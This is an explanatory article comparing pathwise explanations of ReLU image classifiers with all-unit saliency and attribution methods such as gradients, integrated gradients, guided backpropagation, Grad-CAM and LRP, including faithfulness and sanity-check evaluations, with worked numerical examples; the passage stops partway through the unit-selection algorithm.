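# Pathwise explanations compared with saliency and attribution maps that use all units in image classification

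## Attribution maps, units, paths and the scores used to compare them

An attribution map explains a single output of an image classifier by scoring each pixel for how much it contributed to that output. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the photograph. Other names for it are saliency map, importance map and feature attribution. If a network labels a photograph "red fox", one would hope to see high scores on the ears and eyes. High scores on the snow behind the animal would suggest that the label depends on something other than the fox.

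Most methods compute these maps through the whole network, or at least every part that responded to the image. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, proposed using only a connected part of the network, chosen because it supports the class in question. They reported that the resulting maps show an object's key features more clearly. Judging that claim requires knowing what the parts of a network are, what it means to leave some out, and what the scores used to compare maps measure.

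### What an image classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, since each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. The classifier returns one score for each class, and a final step called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Layers of hidden units lie between the input and the scores. Each unit is a single neuron that multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by a set of weights, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs match the labels.

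A convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, applies each of its filters, which are small grids of weights, at every position of the image, and each position gives one unit. The units that share a filter form a channel, so a channel responds to the same pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, wherever it occurs. VGG-16, the network in most of the experiments by Lim and colleagues, has 64 channels in its first layer, each with one unit per pixel position, for a total of about 3.2 million units.

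The network then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU) to the weighted sum, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero. The ReLU can be written as ReLU(x) = x · φ(x), where φ(x) is 1 if x is above zero and 0 otherwise, so it works as a switch. A unit is active for a given image if its value before the ReLU is positive. Inactive units pass nothing to later layers.

The switch is the only thing that keeps such a network from being one large linear formula. An invented network with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden units shows this:

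- A = x₁ + x₂ − 1
- B = x₁ − x₂
- C = x₂ − 2x₁
- class score = 2·ReLU(A) + ReLU(B) + 3·ReLU(C)

For the image (0.9, 0.4), A is 0.3, B is 0.5 and C is −1.4, so only A and B are active and the class score is 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1. Whenever only A and B are active, the score is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + (x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to 3x₁ + x₂ − 2. For the image (0.2, 0.9), the active units are A and C, and the formula becomes −4x₁ + 5x₂ − 2. Both formulas are linear, but which one applies depends on the image.

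The same holds for a network with millions of units. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, call the list of switch positions the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function of the pixels. This is still true with convolution, which is already a weighted sum, and with pooling, which shrinks a channel, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block. For a given image, the position of the largest value in each block is fixed, and pooling passes that value on unchanged.

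### Every active unit, or a selected path

A linear formula is easy to read as an explanation because its coefficients show how much each pixel counts. We can draw the network with the pixels in a row at the bottom, the hidden layers above them and the score for "fox" at the top. Each unit is a dot, and each weight is a line between two dots. We then erase the dots of all the inactive units.

An all-unit map assigns each pixel the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "fox", with respect to that pixel. This gradient is the sum, over every path through active units from the pixel to the score, of the product of the weights along the path. A path-restricted map also leaves out active units that mattered little to the score, and takes the same sum over the remaining paths.

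In the small network above, the all-unit coefficients for the image (0.9, 0.4) are 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. Through unit A alone they are 2 and 2, and through unit B alone they are 1 and −1. The second pixel therefore counts in favour of the class through unit A and against it through unit B, and these effects partly cancel to give the all-unit coefficient of 1. Lim and colleagues object to this kind of mixture because it blends evidence for the class with evidence against it. However, the network used both units, and a map through unit A alone accounts for 0.6 of the total score of 1.1. Selecting units can make an explanation more coherent but less complete, so the choice of units needs a justification and the resulting map needs testing.

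Lim and colleagues define a path as a connected set of hidden units. In a network with three hidden layers, a unit from the first layer and a unit from the third do not form a path alone, since no weight joins them directly. A path is one-way if it has at most one unit in any layer, and multi-way otherwise. A complete path has at least one unit in every hidden layer, while an incomplete one may cover only the upper layers. A path is activated when all its units are active for the image. Khakzar and colleagues use the related word "pathway" for a sub-network made up of a union of such routes from input to output.

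The word "path" has a second meaning in this literature. Integrated gradients, one of the most common all-unit methods, adds up gradients along a line of images from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual photograph. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a path integral, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) classes it among "path-based" methods. This kind of path is a sequence of increasingly visible images. It selects no units, and at every step the gradient runs through all the units that are active for that image.

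### Scores that change the image

The most important property of an attribution map is faithfulness. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the degree to which an explanation reflects the model's actual decision process. Researchers don't know in advance which pixels mattered to the model, so they test faithfulness indirectly, mostly by altering the image according to the map and observing how the model's output changes.

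The two most common tests come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also introduced a method of making maps by covering random parts of the image. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels step by step, highest-ranked first, and records the probability of the class at each step. The insertion score is the area under the resulting curve, and higher is better because a good map should raise the probability early. The deletion test starts from the intact image and replaces pixels with a constant value, again highest-ranked first. The deletion score is also the area under the probability curve, but lower is better.

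Suppose that an insertion curve has only five points. With 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the pixels restored, the probability of "fox" is 0.05, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Between two neighbouring points the area is the width of the step, 0.25, times the average of the two heights:

- from 0 to 25 per cent: 0.25 × 0.325 = 0.08125
- from 25 to 50 per cent: 0.25 × 0.700 = 0.17500
- from 50 to 75 per cent: 0.25 × 0.850 = 0.21250
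- from 75 to 100 per cent: 0.25 × 0.925 = 0.23125

The insertion score is the total, 0.70. A second map of the same photograph might give 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, for an area of about 0.46. The two curves have the same ends because insertion always starts from the same blur and finishes with the same photograph, and only the order in between depends on the map. Petsiuk and colleagues obtained an insertion score of 0.727 and a deletion score of 0.108 for their own method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the network ResNet-50. Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, scored 0.677 and 0.123.

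Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately use different fillers for insertion and deletion. In insertion, restoring pixels on a blank canvas can create false evidence. For example, an oval patch with sharp edges may look like a balloon to the classifier. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem. In deletion, they overwrite the pixels instead, because blurring a small region removes too little. A good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

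Least-relevant-first removal starts with the pixels that the map ranks lowest and checks how many can be removed before the output changes. Khakzar and colleagues use it to test whether the highlighted pixels suffice for the classification and whether the map avoids crediting pixels that do not matter. It is closely related to insertion, because removing the lowest-ranked 75 per cent of pixels leaves the same pixels as restoring the top 25 per cent. With the same filler, the two tests would pass through the same images in opposite order.

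All these tests use images unlike anything in the network's training data, so the probability may fall because the removed pixels were important or only because the grey patches are unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with remove-and-retrain, a test that requires considerable computation. In every training and test image, it replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour. It then trains a network from scratch on the altered data and measures its accuracy, averaged over five training runs. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better map.

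A control experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why retraining matters. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of intact ImageNet test images correctly. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed at random, the same network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, while networks newly trained on such images still reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, since the remaining pixels held enough information to classify many of them. The researchers found the same effect on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They removed the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove.

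Retraining takes computing time, and it also means that the network being tested is no longer the one the map explains. If several regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, even if the original network used only one.

### Scores that leave the image alone

Localisation scores compare the map with a box or mask that a person has drawn to mark the object; a mask follows the object's outline. The simplest is the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box, and the score is the share of maps that hit. Other localisation scores measure how much the highlighted area overlaps the marked area.

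These scores are easy to understand, but they measure agreement with a person. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognised the car partly by the road, a map that correctly shows the road gets a lower score. Khakzar and colleagues also object that localisation can penalise the correct method. A high localisation score is good evidence of faithfulness only where there is separate reason to think the classifier relies on the object itself.

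*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the parameter randomisation test, based on the idea that a map that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. The researchers replaced the weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working towards the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. They measured similarity using two measures of visual structure and the rank correlation between the maps' pixel scores.

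Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals during the backward pass and produces crisp images, showed no change however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of an Inception v3 network had been randomized, although the signs of the pixel scores were scrambled almost immediately. The test can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the weights may still highlight the wrong pixels.

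### Sharpness and faithfulness

Sharpness is the extent to which a map concentrates its weight on small, distinct parts of the object. It is a property of the map itself, so much of it can be measured without running the classifier. The usual first step is to divide the absolute value of each pixel's score by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives each pixel's share of the weight.

Entropy is then the sum of −p·log₂(p) over all the shares p. It is highest when every pixel has the same share and zero when one pixel has everything. The Gini index, familiar as a measure of income inequality, runs the other way, and Chalasani and colleagues use it to measure how sparse a map is. In the form that appears in *H-Sets* (2026), where sparsity and faithfulness are two separate metrics, one sorts the d shares from smallest to largest and computes

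G = 1 − 2 · Σ pₖ · (d − k + 0.5) / d

where pₖ is the k-th smallest share. Four maps of a four-pixel image give the following values.

| Shares of the four pixels | Entropy (bits) | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0 | 1.16 | 0.55 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The highest possible Gini index for a map of d pixels is 1 − 1/d, which is 0.75 for four pixels and almost 1 for a full-size photograph. The two middle rows show that the measures can disagree, since the second map is sharper by entropy but the third is sharper by the Gini index. Neither measure depends on pixel position, so a hundred bright pixels scattered over the image score the same as a hundred that form an ear. Both therefore measure how concentrated the attribution is, but not whether it highlights the "distinct parts" in the definition.

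A map's sharpness also depends on how the network was trained and on the images. Chalasani and colleagues kept the method fixed and trained the network on images altered to mislead it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 per cent. Images with large black areas, such as handwritten digits, tend to give sparse maps in any case. Sharpness scores are therefore comparable only for the same network and the same images.

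Insertion and deletion scores use only the order of the pixels, as Myana and colleagues point out, so they give little information about how concentrated a map's attribution is. For example, a map with shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a Gini index of 0.25. Squaring each share and dividing by the new total raises the index to 0.42, but the order and both scores stay the same. In experiments by Myana and colleagues, their variant of integrated gradients led the next-best method by an average of only 0.44 per cent on three ranking-based scores, but by about 24 per cent on localisation.

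Where sharpness does change the ranking, the change may not reflect faithfulness. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that spread-out maps tend to gain on insertion and sharper ones on deletion. There is stronger evidence that remove-and-retrain favours blurred maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo removed 90 per cent of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as a single random rectangle. Retrained accuracy was 0.62 with the pixels and 0.05 with the rectangle, so the rectangle would count as by far the better explanation, even though neither choice depended on the classifier. Blurring existing maps, which cannot add information about the network, improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

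A sharp map can still be wrong. If the four-pixel classifier uses only the last pixel and a map puts all its weight on the first, the map has the best possible Gini index, but deleting the pixel it highlights doesn't change the classifier's output. Something similar seems to happen with real methods. In *GANMEX* (2020), integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produced maps about as sparse as those of its best competitor, but the researchers suspected that the maps were sparse partly because they wrongly hid some key features. Adebayo and colleagues ran an ordinary edge detector, which had no access to the classifier, over ImageNet photographs and got crisp outlines strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

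## Maps computed through every active unit

Most all-unit maps start from the gradient of the class score. Some show the gradient unchanged, some multiply it by the image or average it over many images, and some change the rule for passing it back through the network. The pathwise explanation changes which units the gradient passes through, so comparing it with these maps requires knowing which terms the ordinary gradient sums.

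### The gradient as a sum over paths

The derivation only needs repeated substitution. Take a network with two hidden layers and, for the moment, no biases. Let gⱼ be the value of unit j in the first layer before the ReLU, and hₖ the value of unit k in the second. With ReLU(h) written as h · φ(h), the class score is

f(x) = Σₖ vₖ · hₖ · φ(hₖ)

where vₖ is the weight of unit k in the score. Each hₖ is a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, with weights Wₖⱼ, and each gⱼ is a weighted sum of pixels, with weights Uⱼᵢ. Substituting both gives

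f(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ vₖ · Wₖⱼ · Uⱼᵢ · φ(hₖ) · φ(gⱼ) · xᵢ

Each term belongs to one route from pixel i through units j and k to the score. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units using Duality*, call the product of the weights along a route its value and the product of the switches its activity. The activity is 1 if every unit on the route is active and 0 otherwise. The full expansion by Lim and colleagues shows that biases add terms of the same form that start at a hidden unit instead of a pixel.

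A small enough change to a pixel flips no switch, unless some unit sits exactly at zero. We can therefore treat the switches as constants and take the derivative:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ vₖ · Wₖⱼ · Uⱼᵢ · φ(hₖ) · φ(gⱼ)

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the path sum from the previous section, with one product of weights for each active one-way path from the pixel to the score. A path with an odd number of negative weights contributes a negative product, so paths can cancel. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which treats attribution as a game between two players, proves more generally that the gradient is the difference between two non-negative totals, one for the paths that support the output and one for those that oppose it. A gradient map shows only this difference, so the two totals can't be recovered from it.

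### Unwrapping a network into its local formula

The same result follows from matrix algebra. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, introduced a procedure called unwrapping, which turns a trained network into a collection of linear models. For a given input, they write the switches of each hidden layer as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. For a network with L hidden layers, the weights of the local linear model are

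w = W⁽ᴸ⁾ · D⁽ᴸ⁾ · W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ · … · D⁽¹⁾ · W⁽⁰⁾

Matrix multiplication sums over every unit in between, so this product gives exactly the path sum above. In the small network from the previous section, unit C is inactive for the image (0.9, 0.4), so the matrix changes the output weights from (2, 1, 3) to (2, 1, 0). Multiplying these by the first-layer weights gives 2 · (1, 1) + 1 · (1, −1) = (3, 1), which is the gradient and matches the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in the formula 3x₁ + x₂ − 2.

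Unwrapping therefore yields two common attribution maps exactly. The saliency map is the local model's weights drawn as an image. Multiplying each weight by its pixel gives input × gradient, here 2.7 and 0.4. Adding these products to the bias of −2 recovers the class score of 1.1. Lim and colleagues note that, apart from an additional bias, the local model is also the linear model of the path that contains every active unit. Unwrapping is thus the limiting case of the pathwise explanation.

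All inputs with the same activation pattern form a convex region of the input space. Sudjianto and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs and six hidden units. Each unit can be on or off, which gives 64 conceivable patterns, but only 22 can occur, so the network has 22 regions. Villani and McBurney (2023) extended the method to convolutional and graph neural networks in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*.

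Villani and McBurney also used the local formula to compute Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. Their result, wᵢ · (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), is input × gradient with each feature measured from its average value x̄ᵢ instead of from zero. However, it requires every partly masked version of the input to stay in the same region, and even the small network fails this condition. With missing pixels set to zero, the score is 0 with neither pixel, 0.9 with only the first, 1.2 with only the second and 1.1 with both. The Shapley values are then 0.40 and 0.70, which reverses the order given by input × gradient. This happens because removing the first pixel switches on unit C, and masking half a photograph probably switches many units on or off.

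In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) present Re3 (ReLU Region Reasoning), which computes the local weights and bias for each input. They report that the resulting formula reproduced every prediction. In 50 runs with different random seeds, Re3 always ranked the features in the same order, as expected, since its calculation involves no random step. LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input, had an average rank correlation between 0.09 and 0.73, depending on the dataset.

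In a network with three hidden layers trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, a change of 0.5 in the standardised inputs left only 6.7 per cent of test samples safely inside their original regions. For a plain network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Barua and colleagues counted between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, almost one for every image. Adding convolutional layers in front reduced the count to between 3,227 and 6,623, but Re3 then treated those layers as fixed preprocessing and explained the prediction in terms of 128 extracted features instead of pixels. An all-unit gradient is therefore exact for the image being explained but may apply to almost no other.

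### Why raw gradients look noisy

Saliency maps usually look like scattered dots that only loosely resemble the object, partly because the network has so many paths. Lakshminarayanan and Singh count the paths in a fully connected network by multiplying the number of inputs by the layer width once for each hidden layer. With 28 by 28 pixels and three hidden layers of 100 units, there are 784 million paths, or one million from each pixel. If half the units in each layer are active, 125,000 paths per pixel remain.

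Suppose each of these paths contributes either 0.001 or −0.001 at random. The positive paths add up to about 62.5 and the negative ones to about −62.5, leaving a remainder that is typically around 0.35 in size. The saliency map shows only this remainder, which can easily differ in sign between neighbouring pixels. Real paths share weights and training gives them structure, so they probably cancel less completely. The example still shows how a pixel can contribute through many paths and receive a score near zero.

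Some structure survives, especially at edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an even area, this pattern tends to be the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

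SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps computed for randomly disturbed copies of the image. RectGrad is based on the idea that weak units cause the noise, so it drops them during the backward pass.

### Multiplying by the image

Input × gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so black pixels, whose value is zero, score zero whatever the network does with them, and bright pixels gain weight. This makes the photograph partly visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues' reasons for using the product include reducing visual diffusion and addressing gradient saturation, where the gradient is small because the class score has stopped responding to further evidence.

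Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the images on the integration path before multiplying:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dt

Here S is the class score and x̄ is now the baseline. In the small network, with a black baseline, unit A stays off until the image reaches 77 per cent of its brightness. The gradient is (1, −1) up to that point and (3, 1) afterwards. The averages are 1.46 and −0.54, and multiplying them by the pixels gives 1.32 and −0.22. These add up to 1.1, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. The second pixel's attribution is negative here but positive under input × gradient, because only unit B was active for most of the integration path. In a linear network the gradient would be the same at every step, and with a black baseline the two methods would agree.

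Blur integrated gradients replaces the brightening with a sharpening. Its formula is easiest to see from the general version. Let γ(t) be the image at stage t of the integration path and γᵢ′(t) the rate at which pixel i is changing:

score of pixel i = ∫₀¹ ∂S(γ(t))/∂γᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

For ordinary integrated gradients, the rate of change is always xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, so it moves outside the integral and gives the earlier formula. For the blurred version, γ starts as a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually regains its detail. A pixel in the middle of an even sky hardly changes along the path, so its score is near zero. Pixels in edges and textures change a lot, so they can get large scores even if they are dark.

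### Guided backpropagation

Ordinary backpropagation lets the gradient through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass. An older technique, DeconvNet, ignores the forward pass and lets a signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. If R is the signal arriving at a unit from above and h is the unit's value before the ReLU, the signal that continues downwards is

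T = R if h > 0 and R > 0, and T = 0 otherwise

In the small network this changes nothing, because A and B both have positive output weights. If unit B instead had a weight of −1, and so counted against the class, the gradient would be 2 · (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 3). Guided backpropagation would block the signal at B and return (2, 2), which is the map through unit A alone.

Guided backpropagation is only loosely an "all-unit" method, because it leaves out active units whenever the backward signal reaching them is negative, however much they matter, and keeps units with weak positive signals. It tests the total signal at each unit, so a path with a negative weight can still contribute if other paths outweigh it. It applies no ReLU after the last step back to the pixels, so pixel scores can be negative.

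Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures than saliency maps. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) compares the two on a ResNet-34 and finds that the guided rule gives fewer high-scoring pixels and a slightly sharper picture. This may suggest that blocking negative signals removes noise and leaves the evidence for the class.

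Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give a different reason. They begin with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. A filter is active on an image patch when its weighted sum with the patch is positive. For a two-pixel patch (1, 0), the active filters are those with a positive first weight. Their second weights are positive and negative equally often, so the average of the active filters points in the same direction as the patch.

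Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters using only positive output weights, so their average does not cancel and the method reproduces the photograph patch by patch. The plain gradient uses output weights of both signs, so the average cancels and only random noise remains. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for filters covering 3 by 3 colour pixels, at most around a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. They extend the result to deeper random networks and show that max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave similarly.

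This proof does not directly cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random, so Nie and colleagues also tested a trained VGG-16. They computed maps for an image of a tabby cat, using the top-scoring class and several randomly chosen classes. In a visual comparison, the saliency map changed greatly from one class to another, while the guided map stayed almost the same. If a method produces similar maps for "tabby" and an unrelated class, its maps cannot show which pixels support "tabby".

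### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the gradient at the last convolutional layer. It first gives each channel k a weight, the average gradient of the class score over the Z positions of that channel:

aₖ = (1/Z) · Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

where Aₖ(p) is the output of the channel at position p. It then adds up the channels and removes negative values:

map = ReLU(Σₖ aₖ · Aₖ)

A Grad-CAM map has one cell for each position in the layer. In VGG-16 the map is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and the enlarged map looks like a soft blob over part of the object. Paths in the lower layers influence the map through the forward pass, but Grad-CAM does not trace them back to individual pixels. Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, each channel has one weight for the whole image, even if it raises the class score in one place and lowers it in another.

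Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map, element by element, with the guided backpropagation map. The result shows fine lines inside the region that Grad-CAM highlighted. The region depends on the class, but the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation and has the same problems.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score itself and divides it among the units below, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, a unit j with relevance Rⱼ passes it down in proportion to what each input contributed:

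Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ · Wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the output of the lower unit i, Wᵢⱼ is the weight from it to unit j, and zⱼ is the value of unit j before its ReLU. The ε-LRP variant adds a small number ε to the denominator to keep the fraction from becoming very large when zⱼ is close to zero.

With a negligible ε, this rule reduces to input × gradient. If the relevance of every unit in a layer equals its output times the gradient of the score with respect to that output, the same is true one layer down, and so on to the pixels. This is because an active unit's output is zⱼ, which cancels the denominator and leaves aᵢ times the weighted sum of the gradients above, and that sum is the gradient with respect to aᵢ. Ancona and colleagues proved the equivalence for ReLU networks without biases, and Adebayo and colleagues cite it along with a matching result for a method called DeepLift. In the small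 network, the pixel scores agree despite the bias, provided that the bias is assigned its own share of −2.

The αβ rule breaks this link by treating positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward*, which derives LRP from a distribution over routes through the network, gives it as follows, apart from a small stabilising term:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · [aᵢWᵢⱼ]⁺ / Pⱼ − β · [aᵢWᵢⱼ]⁻ / Nⱼ) · Rⱼ

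The plus sign keeps only positive contributions, and the minus sign keeps only the sizes of negative ones. Pⱼ and Nⱼ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions to unit j, including its bias. The difference α − β is usually 1, so that the relevance adds up to the score. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the negative contributions and gives the z+ rule, also known as Excitation Backprop.

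In the small network, the score of 1.1 splits into 0.6 for unit A and 0.5 for unit B. Unit A received 0.9 and 0.4 from the pixels and −1 from its bias. The z+ rule leaves out the bias and divides the 0.6 between the pixels in the ratio 9 to 4. Unit B received 0.9 and −0.4, so the first pixel gets the entire 0.5. The totals are 0.92 for the first pixel and 0.18 for the second. Using α = 2 and β = 1 for the step from the units to the pixels instead gives 1.83 and −0.13.

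| Map of the image (0.9, 0.4), class score 1.1 | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient, or ε-LRP with ε near zero | 2.70 | 0.40 | 3.10 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1.32 | −0.22 | 1.10 |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = 1 in the last step | 1.83 | −0.13 | 1.70 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.92 | 0.18 | 1.10 |

All four maps explain the same score from the same network, but they differ on whether the second pixel helped or hurt the class. For a photograph with a positive class score, the z+ rule produces a map with no negative scores. Setting β above zero restores negative scores for pixels that counted against the class.

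### Maps of randomised networks

Guided Grad-CAM failed the parameter randomisation test in the same way as guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues found this on Inception v3 and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They drew the replacement weights from a truncated normal distribution and got identical results with a uniform distribution.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient maps differed substantially between the two networks. But guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the strokes of a digit in the network trained on shuffled labels, so a viewer could have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

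Integrated gradients and input × gradient also kept the outline of the object in this test. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication by the image. Multiplying the image by random numbers instead of the gradient also preserves much of the image's structure, especially if most of the picture is black.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) makes a separate argument about LRP rules such as z+. It proves that, apart from some special cases, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches rank 1, where all columns point in the same direction. The z+ rule multiplies one such matrix per layer. For example, if each of four layers uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the product has rows (41, 40) and (40, 41). Relevance that starts entirely at the first unit on top gives (41, 40) at the bottom, and relevance that starts at the second gives (40, 41). The two maps are almost identical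 after only four layers, so what happens near the output barely affects the map.

This proof does not cover guided backpropagation, because that method uses matrices with negative entries. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a single explanation for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and LRP, based on how closely their maps align with the input. It also reports an earlier observation that many of these methods do well in tests that cover parts of the image, even though their maps hardly change when the network's weights are changed. A good score on these tests therefore does not guarantee that a map depends on what the network has learned.

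The problem persists in recent results. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that ε-LRP maps of a VGG-16 kept a rank correlation of 0.34 in absolute value with the original maps after every layer was randomized. For a ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, the correlation was 0.45 with the αβ rule. The ε-LRP result may come partly from the image itself, because that rule is close to input × gradient.

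However, the same experiments suggest that comparing maps misses some of the change. The researchers also measured the distance between the two networks' backward calculations, or how differently relevance travels through them. This distance rose as soon as the first layer was random and levelled off near the value for two completely random networks. Across images, it had almost no relation to the similarity of the maps, with rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value. Adding up the results at the pixels hid much of the change in the calculation. The maps still fail, because someone who sees only the map cannot tell the two networks apart.

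*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) re-examined the test and found that maps from all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified, including DeepLift, changed when the weights were randomized. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was random. This supports distinguishing methods that use the true gradient from those that alter it during backpropagation.

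*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a more fundamental objection to the test, which is that its outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains one central object, its outline looks like a reasonable explanation for almost any network. The researchers built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer either method. The result is compatible with the tabby experiment, which compared classes within a single network rather than networks trained for different tasks. Guided backpropagation may show which objects a network has learned to use and still fail to separate the evidence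 for different classes.

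## How a pathwise explanation is built

Lim and colleagues first use an algorithm to select a path of units, then apply a formula that can turn any path into a map. The algorithm chooses units by how strongly each one favours a given class over the others. Guided backpropagation instead drops active units while the signal travels down the network, based on the signal's sign.

### From a path to a map

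A path is a connected set of hidden units, and its depth is the number of layers in which it has units. Take a network with three hidden layers and write h₂⁽¹⁾ for the second unit of the first layer:

- {h₁⁽¹⁾, h₁⁽²⁾, h₁⁽³⁾} is a one-way complete path with a depth of 3.
- {h₁⁽¹⁾, h₂⁽¹⁾, h₁⁽²⁾} is a multi-way incomplete path with a depth of 2, since it has two units in the first layer and none in the third.

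Each one-way complete path contributes one product of weights to the sum over paths from the previous section. In a network with two hidden layers, a path p through unit j of the first layer and unit k of the second has the weights and bias

Wᵖ = vₖ · Wₖⱼ · Uⱼ and bᵖ = vₖ · Wₖⱼ · cⱼ

where Uⱼ is the list of weights from the pixels to unit j, cⱼ is that unit's bias, and the other symbols are the same as in that sum. Each further hidden layer adds a factor. The linear model of the path is

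fᵖ(x) = (Wᵖ · x + bᵖ) · φ(gⱼ) · φ(hₖ)

and the two switches make it zero unless both units are active.

For a multi-way complete path, Lim and colleagues add up the weights and biases of all the one-way complete paths inside it. A multi-way path with two units in each of two layers contains four one-way paths, and one with ten units in each of 15 layers contains 10¹⁵. Deleting the units outside the multi-way path from the weight matrices and multiplying what remains gives the same sum without listing every one-way path.

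In the attribution map, pixel i scores Wᵢᵖ · xᵢ, its path weight times its value. This is input × gradient computed with fewer units, so black pixels still score zero and the photograph is still visible in the map. The map omits the path's bias.

### Choosing the units

The algorithm needs a target class, a width (the largest number of units to keep in any layer), a depth and a threshold. Lim and colleagues always set the threshold at 1 divided by the number of classes. The steps are:

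1. Start at the top hidden layer. Multiply each unit's value by the gradient of each class score with respect to that unit, which gives the unit's contribution to every class.
2. Apply a softmax to each unit's contributions across the classes, and take the share that falls to the target class as the unit's importance.
3. Keep the units with the highest importance, up to the width, and discard any that do not exceed the threshold.
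4. Move down one layer and repeat steps 1 to 3, counting only contributions that pass through the units kept above.
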